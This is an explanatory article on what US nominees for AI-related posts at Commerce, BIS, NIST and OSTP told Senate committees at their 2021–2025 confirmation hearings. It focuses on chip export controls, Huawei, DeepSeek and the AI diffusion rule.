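# What US nominees overseeing AI policy told the Senate at their confirmation hearings, 2021–2025

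## Which nominees answered to the Senate for AI policy, and what does the record contain?

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president appoints senior federal officials "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate". For the more important posts, a committee of senators questions the nominee at a public confirmation hearing before the full Senate votes. The heads of the Commerce Department, its export control bureau, its standards institute and the White House science office all shape US policy on artificial intelligence and go through this process.

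Ten nominees for these posts testified between 2021 and 2025. President Biden chose six of them, including Gina Raimondo, then governor of Rhode Island, for Secretary of Commerce; Alan Estevez and Thea Rozman Kendler for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports; and Laurie Locascio for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He also chose the geneticist Eric Lander for the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), then the engineer Arati Prabhakar after Lander resigned in early 2022. In his second administration, President Trump chose Howard Lutnick, head of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, for Secretary of Commerce; Michael Kratsios, US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, for OSTP; and Landon Heid and the trade lawyer Jeffrey Kessler for BIS. All ten nominees except Heid took office.

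### What the four offices can do about AI

The Secretary of Commerce oversees both BIS and NIST, and so has authority over chip export rules and the government's testing of AI models. The Secretary also distributes federal money for chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. AI is only one of many subjects the Secretary handles. At Lutnick's hearing, chairman Ted Cruz listed AI leadership and export controls beside oil exploration, radio spectrum and commercial space, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, put BIS at the top of the Secretary's duties, but noted that the agency for oceans and weather takes 60 percent of the department's budget. Four years earlier, senators' questions to Raimondo also ranged widely, from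 fisheries management to international trade, according to Roll Call's *Raimondo gets bipartisan Senate nod to lead Commerce* (2021).

BIS has the most direct power over AI, because it can stop the hardware from leaving the country. It decides which chips and chipmaking machines need an export licence, rules on the applications, and places foreign companies on the Entity List, which bars most sales to them without a licence. An under secretary runs the bureau, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also requires two assistant secretaries, according to CM Trade Law's *Presidential Nominees Join the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2022). Kendler was the assistant secretary for export administration, and Trump later picked Heid for the post. Whoever holds it chairs the committee that settles disputes between agencies over licence applications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's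 *Thea Kendler*. These posts had often been vacant or filled by acting officials. In July 2022 the Banking Committee's chairman, Sherrod Brown (2022), said that BIS had a fully confirmed leadership for the first time since the 2018 act. Under those leaders, BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips three months later.

NIST develops ways to measure how AI systems perform and writes voluntary standards, but it has no power to compel companies to do anything. Its standards matter to the extent that companies, federal buyers and foreign governments adopt them. From November 2023 NIST also housed the AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models by agreement with their developers. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The institute's head does not need Senate confirmation, so the NIST director and the Secretary of Commerce are the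 confirmed officials who answer for its work.

Congress created the post of OSTP director in 1976 (Thomas, 2021, *Eric Lander Takes Helm at OSTP*). The director advises the president and coordinates science and technology policy across agencies. In AI policy, that has meant drafting strategies and shaping executive orders. OSTP does not grant licences or enforce rules, so it has roughly as much influence as the president chooses to give it.

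### Why two committees share the nominees

Raimondo, Lutnick, Locascio and both administrations' OSTP nominees went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The BIS nominees went to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department, because Senate Rule XXV assigns export controls to the Banking Committee. The rule assigns science policy and "standards and measurement" to the Commerce Committee. The Senate uses these subject assignments for nominations as well as bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Presidential Nominations* (2025).

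The head of BIS and the Secretary who supervises that official therefore answer to different groups of senators. The Commerce Committee can press a future Secretary about chips for China, as it did in 2025, but the Banking Committee writes the export control statute and has no hearing with the Secretary before the vote. A few senators, including Andy Kim and Cynthia Lummis in 2025, sit on both committees and can question both nominees.

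### From nomination to vote

The president sends the Senate a written nomination, and the Senate's executive clerk refers it to the relevant committee. The committee collects a résumé and a financial disclosure form that government ethics officials have reviewed. Some committees also see a summary of the FBI's background check. Nominees often meet staff before any hearing, and senior ones may meet senators in private. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the Senate has historically confirmed about half of civilian appointees without a hearing.

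After the hearing, the committee can send the nomination to the full Senate with a favourable report, an unfavourable report or no recommendation. It can also do nothing, which happens more often than an unfavourable report. The majority leader normally decides when a reported nomination reaches the floor. Debate has no fixed limit, so the leader may need a vote, called cloture, to end it. Since 2013, cloture on executive nominees has required only a simple majority. After cloture, debate can continue for up to 30 hours for heads of departments such as Commerce, and up to two hours for the BIS, NIST and OSTP posts. Confirmation also takes a simple majority.

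A minority can therefore delay a nominee but not block one. Any senator may ask their party leader to delay a nomination, sometimes to win concessions on an unrelated matter. When a Senate session ends, pending nominations go back to the president unless senators unanimously agree to keep them.

The Banking Committee approved Heid's nomination 13 to 11, along party lines, on 6 May 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls* (2025). The nomination then stayed on the Senate's calendar for about four months, until Trump withdrew it in September. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported concern that the withdrawal pointed to a softer line on China.

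| Nominee | Post | Committee | Hearing | Final vote or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina Raimondo | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce | 26 January 2021 | 84–15, 2 March 2021 |
| Eric Lander | Director, OSTP | Commerce | 29 April 2021 | Voice vote, 28 May 2021 |
| Alan Estevez | Under Secretary, BIS | Banking | 21 September 2021 | No recorded count, 31 March 2022 |
| Thea Rozman Kendler | Assistant Secretary, BIS | Banking | 21 September 2021 | Unanimous, by BIS's account; took office 20 December 2021 |
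| Laurie Locascio | Director, NIST | Commerce | 2021–22, exact date unverified | Confirmation in April 2022 |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director, OSTP | Commerce | 20 July 2022 | 56–40, 22 September 2022 |
| Howard Lutnick | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce | 29 January 2025 | 51–45, 18 February 2025 |
| Michael Kratsios | Director, OSTP | Commerce | 25 February 2025 | 74–25, 25 March 2025 |
| Jeffrey Kessler | Under Secretary, BIS | Banking | 27 February 2025 | 54–45, 13 March 2025 |
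| Landon Heid | Assistant Secretary, BIS | Banking | 10 April 2025 | Withdrawal by the president, September 2025 |

Confirmation votes for Commerce Department posts became closer. The Senate confirmed Raimondo 84–15, according to the Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, March 2, 2021* (2021), and later confirmed Lutnick 51–45. At BIS, it confirmed Kessler 54–45, according to ExecutiveGov's *Jeffrey Kessler Confirmed as DOC Under Secretary for Industry, Security*, after approving two earlier nominees without a roll call. Kratsios is the exception among Trump's choices, with the Commerce Committee backing the nomination 24–4, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Moves OSTP Director Nomination to Full Senate*, a report from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies.

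A confirmation without a recorded vote count is not necessarily unanimous. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) called Estevez's confirmation unanimous, but the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2022) lists it without a tally. Lander was confirmed by voice vote, but ten days later Senator Mike Lee (2021) stated in *Confirmation of Eric S. Lander* that he opposed the nominee and that senators had agreed to skip the roll call. Vote totals are also little evidence of senators' views on AI. Peterson (2021) reported in *Lander Nomination Grinds Its Way Through Senate* that Lander's hearing, for example, dwelt on personal controversies and equity in science.

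NIST is missing from the 2025 rows because Trump did not nominate a director until October of that year, when he chose Arvind Raman, dean of engineering at Purdue University. The Commerce Committee held Raman's hearing on 5 March 2026 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Hearing for NASA and NIST Nominees*, 2026). According to Manufacturing Dive, the committee approved him by 16 to 12 a week later, and the full Senate then confirmed him in a package of nominees by 46 to 43. ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026) places that vote in the week of 20 May. The Senate has been able to confirm executive nominees in groups by simple majority only since September 2025. Craig Burkhardt led NIST as acting director from January 2025 until Raman arrived, so the institute had no confirmed head when the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute.

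### The events between the hearings

Six of the ten nominees testified before generative AI became a political subject, and four after. These dates separate the two groups:

- **7 October 2022:** BIS issues the first broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment to make them, to China.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **November 2023:** Raimondo announces the AI Safety Institute at NIST.
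- **13 January 2025:** The Biden administration announces the AI diffusion rule, which limits exports of advanced AI chips country by country.
- **20 January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that performs close to the best American ones.

None of the ten had a hearing between July 2022 and January 2025. Senators could question Biden's officials about the chip controls and the AI Safety Institute at oversight hearings, but not before voting to confirm them. AI came up early in the 2025 confirmation hearings. Two days before Lutnick's, the chip designer Nvidia had lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors reacted to R1, and Cantwell brought up the loss in her opening remarks.

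### How much weight the testimony can bear

The record of a hearing includes a prepared statement, a transcript of the questioning and, usually, written answers. Nominees submit the prepared statement in advance, and the administration normally clears it, so it is good evidence of what the White House wanted on the record. The statement is short. Lutnick's and Kratsios's each take up about a page in the printed volumes.

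Oral questioning is less scripted. Each senator typically gets about five minutes, including the time spent asking the question. A senator who wants a firm answer has to ask something narrow, and a nominee who does not want to give one can talk until the time runs out. In the Lutnick transcript, most senators' turns fill about two pages. Committees also group nominees, which leaves even fewer questions for each one. Kratsios appeared with a nominee for the Federal Trade Commission. Estevez and Kendler shared their session with two Treasury nominees, according to the Senate Banking Committee chairman's opening remarks that day, *Brown* (2021). Nominees' answers under this pressure are still the best available evidence of their personal views, particularly when a senator follows up.

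Written questions for the record go into much more detail. Lutnick answered 19 senators in writing, and the replies start on page 121 of the volume and run to nearly 50 pages, including about 15 for Cantwell's questions and his answers to them. Kratsios answered 12 senators. Nominees have time to be exact in writing and usually have help from the administration's staff, so a written answer is a better guide to the administration's position than to the nominee's own thinking. The wording also deserves close reading, since a promise to "review" a policy commits the nominee to very little.

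Nothing in this record legally binds the official after confirmation. The Congressional Research Service describes "extracting promises from nominees" as one way senators influence policy, but senators lose most of that leverage once they vote. Under Senate rules, they can move to reconsider a confirmation only on the day of the vote or the next two days of executive session. After that, the official works for the president, who can overrule or dismiss them. Changing a policy is not a crime, though knowingly lying to Congress can be. Senators who feel misled can call the official back to testify, cut the agency's budget or hold up later nominees.

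The only promise that committees routinely make a formal condition is about testifying. Congress.wiki's *Assistant Secretary of Commerce* shows that Heid's nomination reached the Senate's calendar "subject to nominee's commitment to respond to requests to appear and testify". Nominees can decline to make any promises about policy. FABBS reported that when senators asked Kratsios about cuts to federal research funding, Kratsios replied that an OSTP director would follow what the president thought best.

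## What did the nominees of 2021 say about China and export controls?

In 2021, senators' questions about China to President Biden's Commerce Department nominees were mostly about Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. The Trump administration had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. In 2020 it widened the "foreign direct product rule", so that foreign factories also needed a US licence to sell Huawei many of the chips they made with American tools. That December it added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the list. Republicans asked whether the new administration would keep these restrictions.

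### Raimondo and the Huawei dispute

Raimondo's prepared statement, *Testimony of Governor Gina M. Raimondo* (2021), mentions China once, as a source of unfair trade practices. At the hearing, Ted Cruz asked Raimondo to commit to keeping Huawei on the Entity List. Raimondo promised only to "review the policy, consult with you, consult with industry, consult with our allies" and then decide what was best for national and economic security, according to GoLocalProv's *Raimondo Blasts China for "Anti-Competitive" Behavior, Won't Commit to Keeping Huawei Sanctions* (2021). Asked about Chinese companies listed for helping to monitor Uyghurs, Raimondo offered to "continue working" with Cruz. Raimondo was firmer about export controls in general, pledging to use the Entity List and tariffs "to the fullest extent possible", according to Delaney of the South China Morning Post.

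Cruz repeated the question in writing. In *Responses to Questions for the Record for Governor Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo called equipment from "untrusted vendors" a threat to the United States and its allies, and promised to keep it out of American networks. That promise concerns buying from Huawei, but the Entity List governs sales to the company. Cruz also named seven Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, and asked whether all of them would stay listed. Raimondo came closer to an answer here, replying that she had "no reason to believe" any listed company did not belong there. This was still not a commitment, because she also asked for a briefing on the companies after confirmation.

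Republican senators Tom Cotton, Ben Sasse and Marco Rubio had written to Raimondo to ask whether she could conceive of any scenario in which she would delist Huawei or relax the foreign direct product rule for 5G technology. They argued that a review was worth having only if it led to tighter restrictions, and that Beijing was testing the new administration's resolve. According to Nextgov's *Republican Senators Question Commerce Nominee's Commitment to Keep Up Huawei Pressure* (2021), Cruz spoke at the hearing of "chatter" that the administration was considering "going easy on China", but cited no evidence.

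House Republicans called for a hold on Raimondo's nomination after the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, also declined to make the commitment at two briefings, according to Representative Andy Barr's office in *Reps. Barr, McCaul, House Republicans Call for Hold on Raimondo Confirmation*. They persuaded one senator to place a hold, Michael McCaul (2021) wrote in *Raimondo has won confirmation*. Only three Republicans on the Commerce Committee, Cruz, Rick Scott and Marsha Blackburn, voted no in the 21–3 vote, the Washington Examiner reported in *Senate panel advances Biden commerce nominee despite GOP anxiety about Huawei blacklist*.

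According to the trade law firm Barnes Richardson, Psaki responded that the White House was reviewing all of Trump's national security measures, and she too described Huawei as an untrusted vendor. The defence authorisation act for 2020 set conditions on delisting Huawei, and Raimondo endorsed the act's restrictions on the company in her written answers. According to a fact sheet from the office of Representative Scott Fitzgerald, a Republican, the act required Huawei to stay listed until it no longer threatened national security.

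That made an outright delisting unlikely. Cruz and the three letter writers did not ask Raimondo the more practical question of how many licences BIS would grant for sales to Huawei.

### Estevez and Kendler on Huawei

The two BIS nominees appeared before the Banking Committee eight months later and had less trouble with the subject. Estevez called Huawei a national security threat and said he saw no reason to take it off the Entity List "unless things change". Patrick Toomey, the committee's senior Republican, asked in writing what would have to change. Estevez named no conditions, but cited the company's alleged sanctions violations, military ties and theft of intellectual property, and promised to follow the 2020 act (Estevez, 2021, *Questions for Mr. Alan F. Estevez*). According to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, he also agreed to "look at" Honor, a phone brand that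 Huawei had sold.

Kendler came to the hearing from the Justice Department, where she had helped prosecute Huawei. In *Opening Statement of Thea Dwosh Rozman Kendler* (2021), she listed the charge that Huawei operated "as a criminal enterprise" among the work she was proudest of.

Toomey asked both nominees about licences. They described the existing policy, under which BIS judged sales case by case if the goods supported only 4G or older equipment and presumed denial for everything else. Neither offered to change it. The answers in *Questions for Ms. Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2021) match Estevez's nearly word for word on this and most other subjects, and both nominees acknowledged help from department staff.

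SMIC does not appear in either nominee's prepared statement or written answers.

### New technologies, allies and resources

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required BIS to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security and to control their export. Emerging technologies are still in development, while foundational ones, as Estevez put it, are "already in production", often in several countries. Toomey complained that in three years BIS had done nothing about foundational technologies except ask for public comments. Both nominees promised to make the work a priority and to weigh the act's three factors: how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would stop its spread. Neither nominee named a technology they would control.

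Estevez and Kendler quoted the act's preference for controls that several countries adopt together. They would act alone only where a control was tied to important security or foreign policy concerns and effective joint controls were unavailable. Kendler was blunter when she spoke to the committee about keeping technology from human rights abusers: "I wouldn't hesitate to impose unilateral controls, if necessary", according to *U.S. Commerce nominees vow to keep key tech out of China's hands*, a report carried by Air Freight News. Raimondo had also promised to harmonise controls with allies. When Gary Peters raised the case of KLA, an American maker of chipmaking equipment that competes with Japanese and European firms, she promised "a full analysis" before any change in the rules (*Questions for the Record to the Honorable Gina Raimondo*, 2021).

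The nominees said little about whether BIS was big enough for its job. In the *Opening Statement of Alan Estevez* (2021), Estevez promised to make sure staff had the resources they needed. He and Kendler both wrote that they had no reason to doubt the bureau's technical expertise but would also draw on experts at other agencies.

### How far AI came up

AI came up in Raimondo's written answers, but never in connection with exports. Roy Blunt and Marsha Blackburn asked about a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI that Congress had told NIST to write, and Raimondo promised to be "a strong supporter and advocate" of it. Elsewhere AI appears in lists of research fields, next to quantum science and communications. Semiconductors came up far more often, mainly in questions about shortages and about domestic manufacturing and research.

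Estevez's and Kendler's prepared statements and written answers do not mention AI. AI was still part of the task they promised to prioritise. When BIS first asked the public in 2018 which emerging technologies it should control, AI was one of the 14 categories it proposed.

In October 2021, Senators Tom Cotton and Bill Hagerty sent Estevez further questions that gave the best preview of later policy. They asked for tighter limits on China's access to chip design software and chipmaking tools, and for a review of whether to apply the foreign direct product rule to more Chinese companies. Cotton's office published the questions as *Cotton, Hagerty Demand that Estevez Confirm Chinese Communist Party Threat* (2021). Cotton held up the vote on Estevez until answers arrived, according to *Senator Cotton delays vote on Biden's pick*, a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News.

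### Huawei after the confirmations

Huawei stayed on the Entity List throughout the Biden administration, so the fear that dominated Raimondo's confirmation did not come true. She also kept her promise to use the list freely. At a hearing on the department's 2024 budget, she said more than 200 Chinese companies had been added during her tenure, according to WTTL's *China Cloud Under Scrutiny*. BIS did not list Honor.

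In February 2023 Estevez told a House committee that the Trump-era licensing policy, which allowed sales "below 5G, below cloud-level", still stood but was "under assessment", according to the National Law Review. He had described the same policy to Toomey 17 months earlier. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) wrote back that BIS appeared to deny "few if any licenses" to Huawei. That June, Hagerty accused the administration of delaying tougher rules to win meetings with Chinese officials, in *Hagerty Asks Why Biden Administration Is Delaying Expanded Export Controls on Huawei* (2023). In May 2024 BIS revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei.

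### The chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS stopped treating the problem as one of particular companies and restricted a whole class of chips for all of China. A chip needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, if it crossed two thresholds:

- **Processing power:** a score of 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
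- **Connection speed:** 600 gigabytes per second or more for data moving between the chip and other chips. Large AI models train on thousands of chips at once, so slow connections hold them back.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its score is 624 × 8, or 4,992, and its connection speed is exactly 600, so the rule covered it. The rule also restricted the tools, parts and American staff that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips, and extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips and supercomputers.

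Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100 but was legal to sell because its connection speed was only 400. In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed test, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a test of "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of smaller chips. Any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 now needed a licence. Some weaker chips required notice to BIS before a sale. The revision extended the chip licensing requirement to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China, and to the overseas branches of Chinese companies.

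In their 2021 testimony, Estevez and Kendler called the foreign direct product rule an important tool, and both left open the possibility of the United States acting alone, as it did in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers of chipmaking machines, did not announce their own controls until 2023. For some months, American toolmakers therefore faced controls that Japan and the Netherlands had not yet placed on their own companies, as Peters had worried would happen.

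The nominees did not suggest that BIS would try to hold back China's AI industry as a whole. That aim became public in September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The nominees had discussed emerging and foundational technologies at length, but BIS used its authority over them more narrowly, applying it in August 2022 to four items, including software for designing the next generation of chips. It placed the AI chip controls under a different legal heading, "regional stability".

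Estevez and Kendler also answered "Yes" when Toomey asked for a process that gave industry a chance to comment and adequate notice, "except in extraordinary circumstances". BIS issued the 2022 controls as an interim final rule, which takes effect without a draft for public comment, and phased them in over two weeks. It used the same form in 2023, with about a month's notice. The circumstances of the first rule may have been extraordinary, since a long warning would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips, but it is harder to justify the exception for every major chip rule of their tenure.

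### The AI diffusion rule

The last of these rules, announced on 13 January 2025, applied to almost the whole world. It sorted countries into three groups. The United States' 18 closest partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes still could not buy them. BIS capped every other country, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, at the equivalent of about 50,000 top-end chips through 2027, with larger allowances for data centre companies that met security conditions. The rule also introduced the first export controls on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. These controls applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

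Nothing in the 2021 testimony foreshadowed the rule's national caps or its controls on models. The three nominees had described allies as partners who would adopt the same restrictions, but the rule placed restrictions on several allies. BIS again invited comments only after publishing the rule, though it gave most companies 120 days to comply. The Trump administration dropped the rule before that period ended.

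### Were the controls too weak or too strong?

Critics in Congress mostly thought that the Commerce Department had done too little. Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Rubio urged Raimondo to go further even after the 2022 controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Export Controls on China Urged*. In August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC. Raimondo told a House committee that there was no evidence SMIC could make such chips "at scale". That December she also complained publicly that BIS had a budget of about $200 million, the price of a few fighter jets. Her complaint was much franker than anything the nominees said about resources in 2021.

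Chip companies made the opposite complaint. Nvidia called the diffusion rule "misguided", and in May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls "a failure". He said they had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50 and pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, so its view deserves somewhat less weight. But Raimondo had come to partly agree by December 2024, when she told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that investment at home mattered more.

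Defenders of the controls can cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek still built R1, and it reported training the underlying model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 was another design with reduced connection speed, and it was legal to sell to China until the October 2023 revision. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence against the thresholds BIS chose in 2022 than against restricting chips at all.

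## What did the nominees of 2025 promise on AI chips and China?

Lutnick testified nine days after DeepSeek released R1, and senators wanted to know how the company had come so close to the best American models. He told Deb Fischer that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's chips, "which they bought tons of", and on "Meta's open platform", meaning Llama, a model anyone can download. When Todd Young asked about American research leaking to rivals, Lutnick replied that DeepSeek had built its model cheaply from what China had "taken from us, stolen from us, or leveraged from us". He told Ted Budd, "They stole things, they broke in, they have taken our IP", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript.

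Lutnick wanted to back export controls with tariffs. He told Senator Budd that controls alone were "like a whack-a-mole model", because China found a new route whenever the United States closed one. He argued that the threat of higher tariffs would make Beijing take the controls seriously. He did not explain to Budd how tariffs on Chinese goods would deter smugglers in Malaysia or Singapore.

### How DeepSeek got its chips

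Lutnick was right that DeepSeek depended on Nvidia, but DeepSeek's own account involves no stolen chips. Nvidia, rather than DeepSeek, found a way around the 2022 export controls with the H800, which Chinese firms could legally buy until October 2023. In a *Nature* article of September 2025, DeepSeek said that the further training that produced R1 took 512 H800s and cost about $294,000. It also said it owned some A100s, which had been legal to buy before the 2022 controls.

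Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, made this point to Lutnick five days after the hearing, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. They called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and blamed the Commerce Department for leaving the gap open for a year while chip companies lobbied. They also wrote that brokers in Singapore and elsewhere had smuggled tens of thousands of H100s, a faster chip, into China, and that DeepSeek "possibly" had some of them.

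American officials have since made stronger claims. In June 2025, one told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s, but Nvidia disputed this. In February 2026, another told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced line, which no one may legally sell to China. Neither official made their evidence public. If the officials are right, Lutnick's suspicion of DeepSeek was justified, though the case is weaker for its R1 model specifically.

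The remark about Meta fits DeepSeek's early work better than R1. DeepSeek's first language model closely followed the design of Meta's Llama, and the company later used R1's answers to train small versions of Llama. R1 was built on DeepSeek's own model.

Nobody has published evidence of a break-in. The closest thing to one is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. In the week of the hearing, OpenAI said it had seen signs of this. DeepSeek denied doing it deliberately, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation breaks the American companies' terms of service, but chip controls do little to prevent it.

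### Lutnick's written answers

Lutnick was much less forthcoming in his written answers. Maria Cantwell asked what he expected to happen to the AI diffusion rule, which had just come out and was open for comment. Lutnick (2025), in *Democratic Questions for the Record*, replied that he was "not in a position to predict the outcome of this rule" because the Senate had not yet confirmed him. Asked how he would get AI export controls right, he pointed to a trade policy review that Trump had ordered on 20 January. The unfinished review was a fair reason for caution, but senators had to vote without knowing whether a nominee who promised to be "very strong" on China wanted to keep the broadest chip rule BIS had ever issued.

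Cantwell also asked whether BIS needed more money, since it was handling twice as many licence applications as a decade earlier on the same budget. Lutnick called proper resourcing "critical" and promised to work with Congress on the amount. Two months later the administration cut the bureau's funding by $20 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Senators Criticize Administration's BIS Funding Cut* (2025). The cut was 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget for the year, the outlet reported in *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

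### Kessler at the Banking Committee

Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, sent Jeffrey Kessler her questions in a letter the day before his hearing (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She expected the administration to review the diffusion rule and urged Kessler to strengthen it. She also wanted BIS to restrict the H20, the best Nvidia chip still legal to sell in China, and to act against smugglers and the Chinese memory chip maker CXMT. She was more worried that Trump would bargain away export controls. She recalled that in 2018 he had restored the Chinese company ZTE's access to American technology at President Xi Jinping's request.

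In *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler*, Kessler (2025) told the committee that BIS "must do much more" to keep up with China and needed strong enforcement to deter violations, but should not burden American companies with "overly complex rules". He expressed reservations about the diffusion rule at the hearing, and promised in writing to look for "more effective, less burdensome ways" to keep AI technology from adversaries. He would not commit to the rule's requirement that American companies keep half of their computing power in the United States.

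Senators also asked about a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which the research firm TechInsights had found in October 2024 when it took apart Huawei's leading AI processor, the 910B. Huawei's Entity List status essentially barred TSMC from supplying it. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which had ordered hundreds of thousands, according to press reports. Kessler called this "obviously a huge concern" and said BIS should use "the full scope of enforcement and penalty authorities" (Freifeld, 2025, *Report of TSMC chips that went to Huawei 'huge concern'*). TSMC said it obeyed the law and had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

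Kessler's written answers were more guarded when a question named a company or asked for a deadline. Asked whether Huawei and SMIC had broken American law by making 7-nanometre chips with American technology, he declined to prejudge the case but promised to review it, along with the licences the two companies still held. He gave similar answers on CXMT, on Chinese companies that rent computing power remotely, and on whether BIS had enough technical experts. At the hearing he said he wanted enough staff for "muscular enforcement", according to the law firm Buchanan's *Senate Confirms New Leader of BIS*.

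He gave his firmest written answer, "No", when Warren asked whether he could imagine taking a company off the Entity List, or relaxing controls on a technology such as semiconductors, at Xi's request.

Kessler's position on allies seemed to change within weeks of his confirmation. In his statement to the committee, he had called engaging with them "critical." Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025) reported that in March 2025 he told BIS staff he wanted to withdraw from the traditional export control dialogues with allied governments. He planned instead to tell allies which restrictions he wanted, and four senior Democrats in Congress objected, the outlet reported in *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025). He had partly signaled this approach in his written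 answers, which proposed starting with diplomacy but also supported using tariffs on allies that kept selling to restricted Chinese companies, and described the United States as a possible "pacesetter" that could act first and spur others to follow.

### Heid and Peters

Landon Heid, who came to his April 2025 hearing from the House committee on competition with China, was the most specific of the three BIS nominees. Jim Banks, a Republican, worried that DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through Malaysia and Singapore. Heid replied that when BIS listed a company, its subsidiaries stayed off the list unless BIS named them too. A Chinese company could therefore tell the Commerce Department, "That's my Malaysian entity", and import the goods. The Treasury had solved the same problem in financial sanctions by automatically covering any company at least half owned by a sanctioned one. Heid said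 copying that rule would be "a simple fix you could do relatively quickly", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List* (2025). Warren had suggested much the same idea to Kessler, who promised only to consider ways of making the list more effective.

Heid also spoke more favorably of working with allies. He told the committee that the United States "alone does not possess all the world's most advanced technologies", so it needed other countries to adopt matching controls. In *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid*, Heid (2025) accepted unilateral controls when an export posed a serious threat, provided that BIS then worked to get allies to join. He too answered "No" on relaxing controls for Xi. Kessler had offered to review remote access to American computers, but Heid promised to make sure that China could not use it to reach advanced AI technology.

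At Heid's hearing, Pete Ricketts, a Republican, argued against the diffusion rule. He supported its goals but thought it would backfire. He predicted that buyers in the roughly 150 countries that faced limits would turn to China's "unregulated, cheap substitutes", and that companies there might build AI systems that no American export control could reach. This argument depends on China having enough chips to export, which was doubtful in 2025, when Huawei could not make enough for the Chinese market, so it is stronger as a warning about later years.

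David Peters, the nominee for assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified in June 2025 and promised to enforce the controls "aggressively", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Eyes Rigorous Enforcement of Export Controls* (2025). In *Questions for Mr. David Peters*, Peters (2025) wrote "Yes" when asked whether Huawei and SMIC had broken American law with their 7-nanometre chips, which Kessler had declined to judge. But he would not say whether chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates needed strong safeguards against diversion to China, because another part of BIS wrote the rules.

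### The end of the diffusion rule

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, two days before most companies had to comply. MeriTalk reported that a spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a "much simpler rule". This was close to what Kessler had told the Senate. Ricketts and other Republicans had asked Lutnick to act, according to *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, from Senator Wicker's office. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also criticised the rule. The administration preferred to negotiate large chip sales with individual governments, beginning that month with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

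Even Warren accepted part of the criticism. In July 2025 she and Rounds, a Republican on the Banking Committee, wrote to the administration that the rule had been too complicated and burdensome, and that they wanted a replacement with strict security requirements for data centres abroad. A year later, Warren complained in a letter to Kessler that BIS had still not issued one (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

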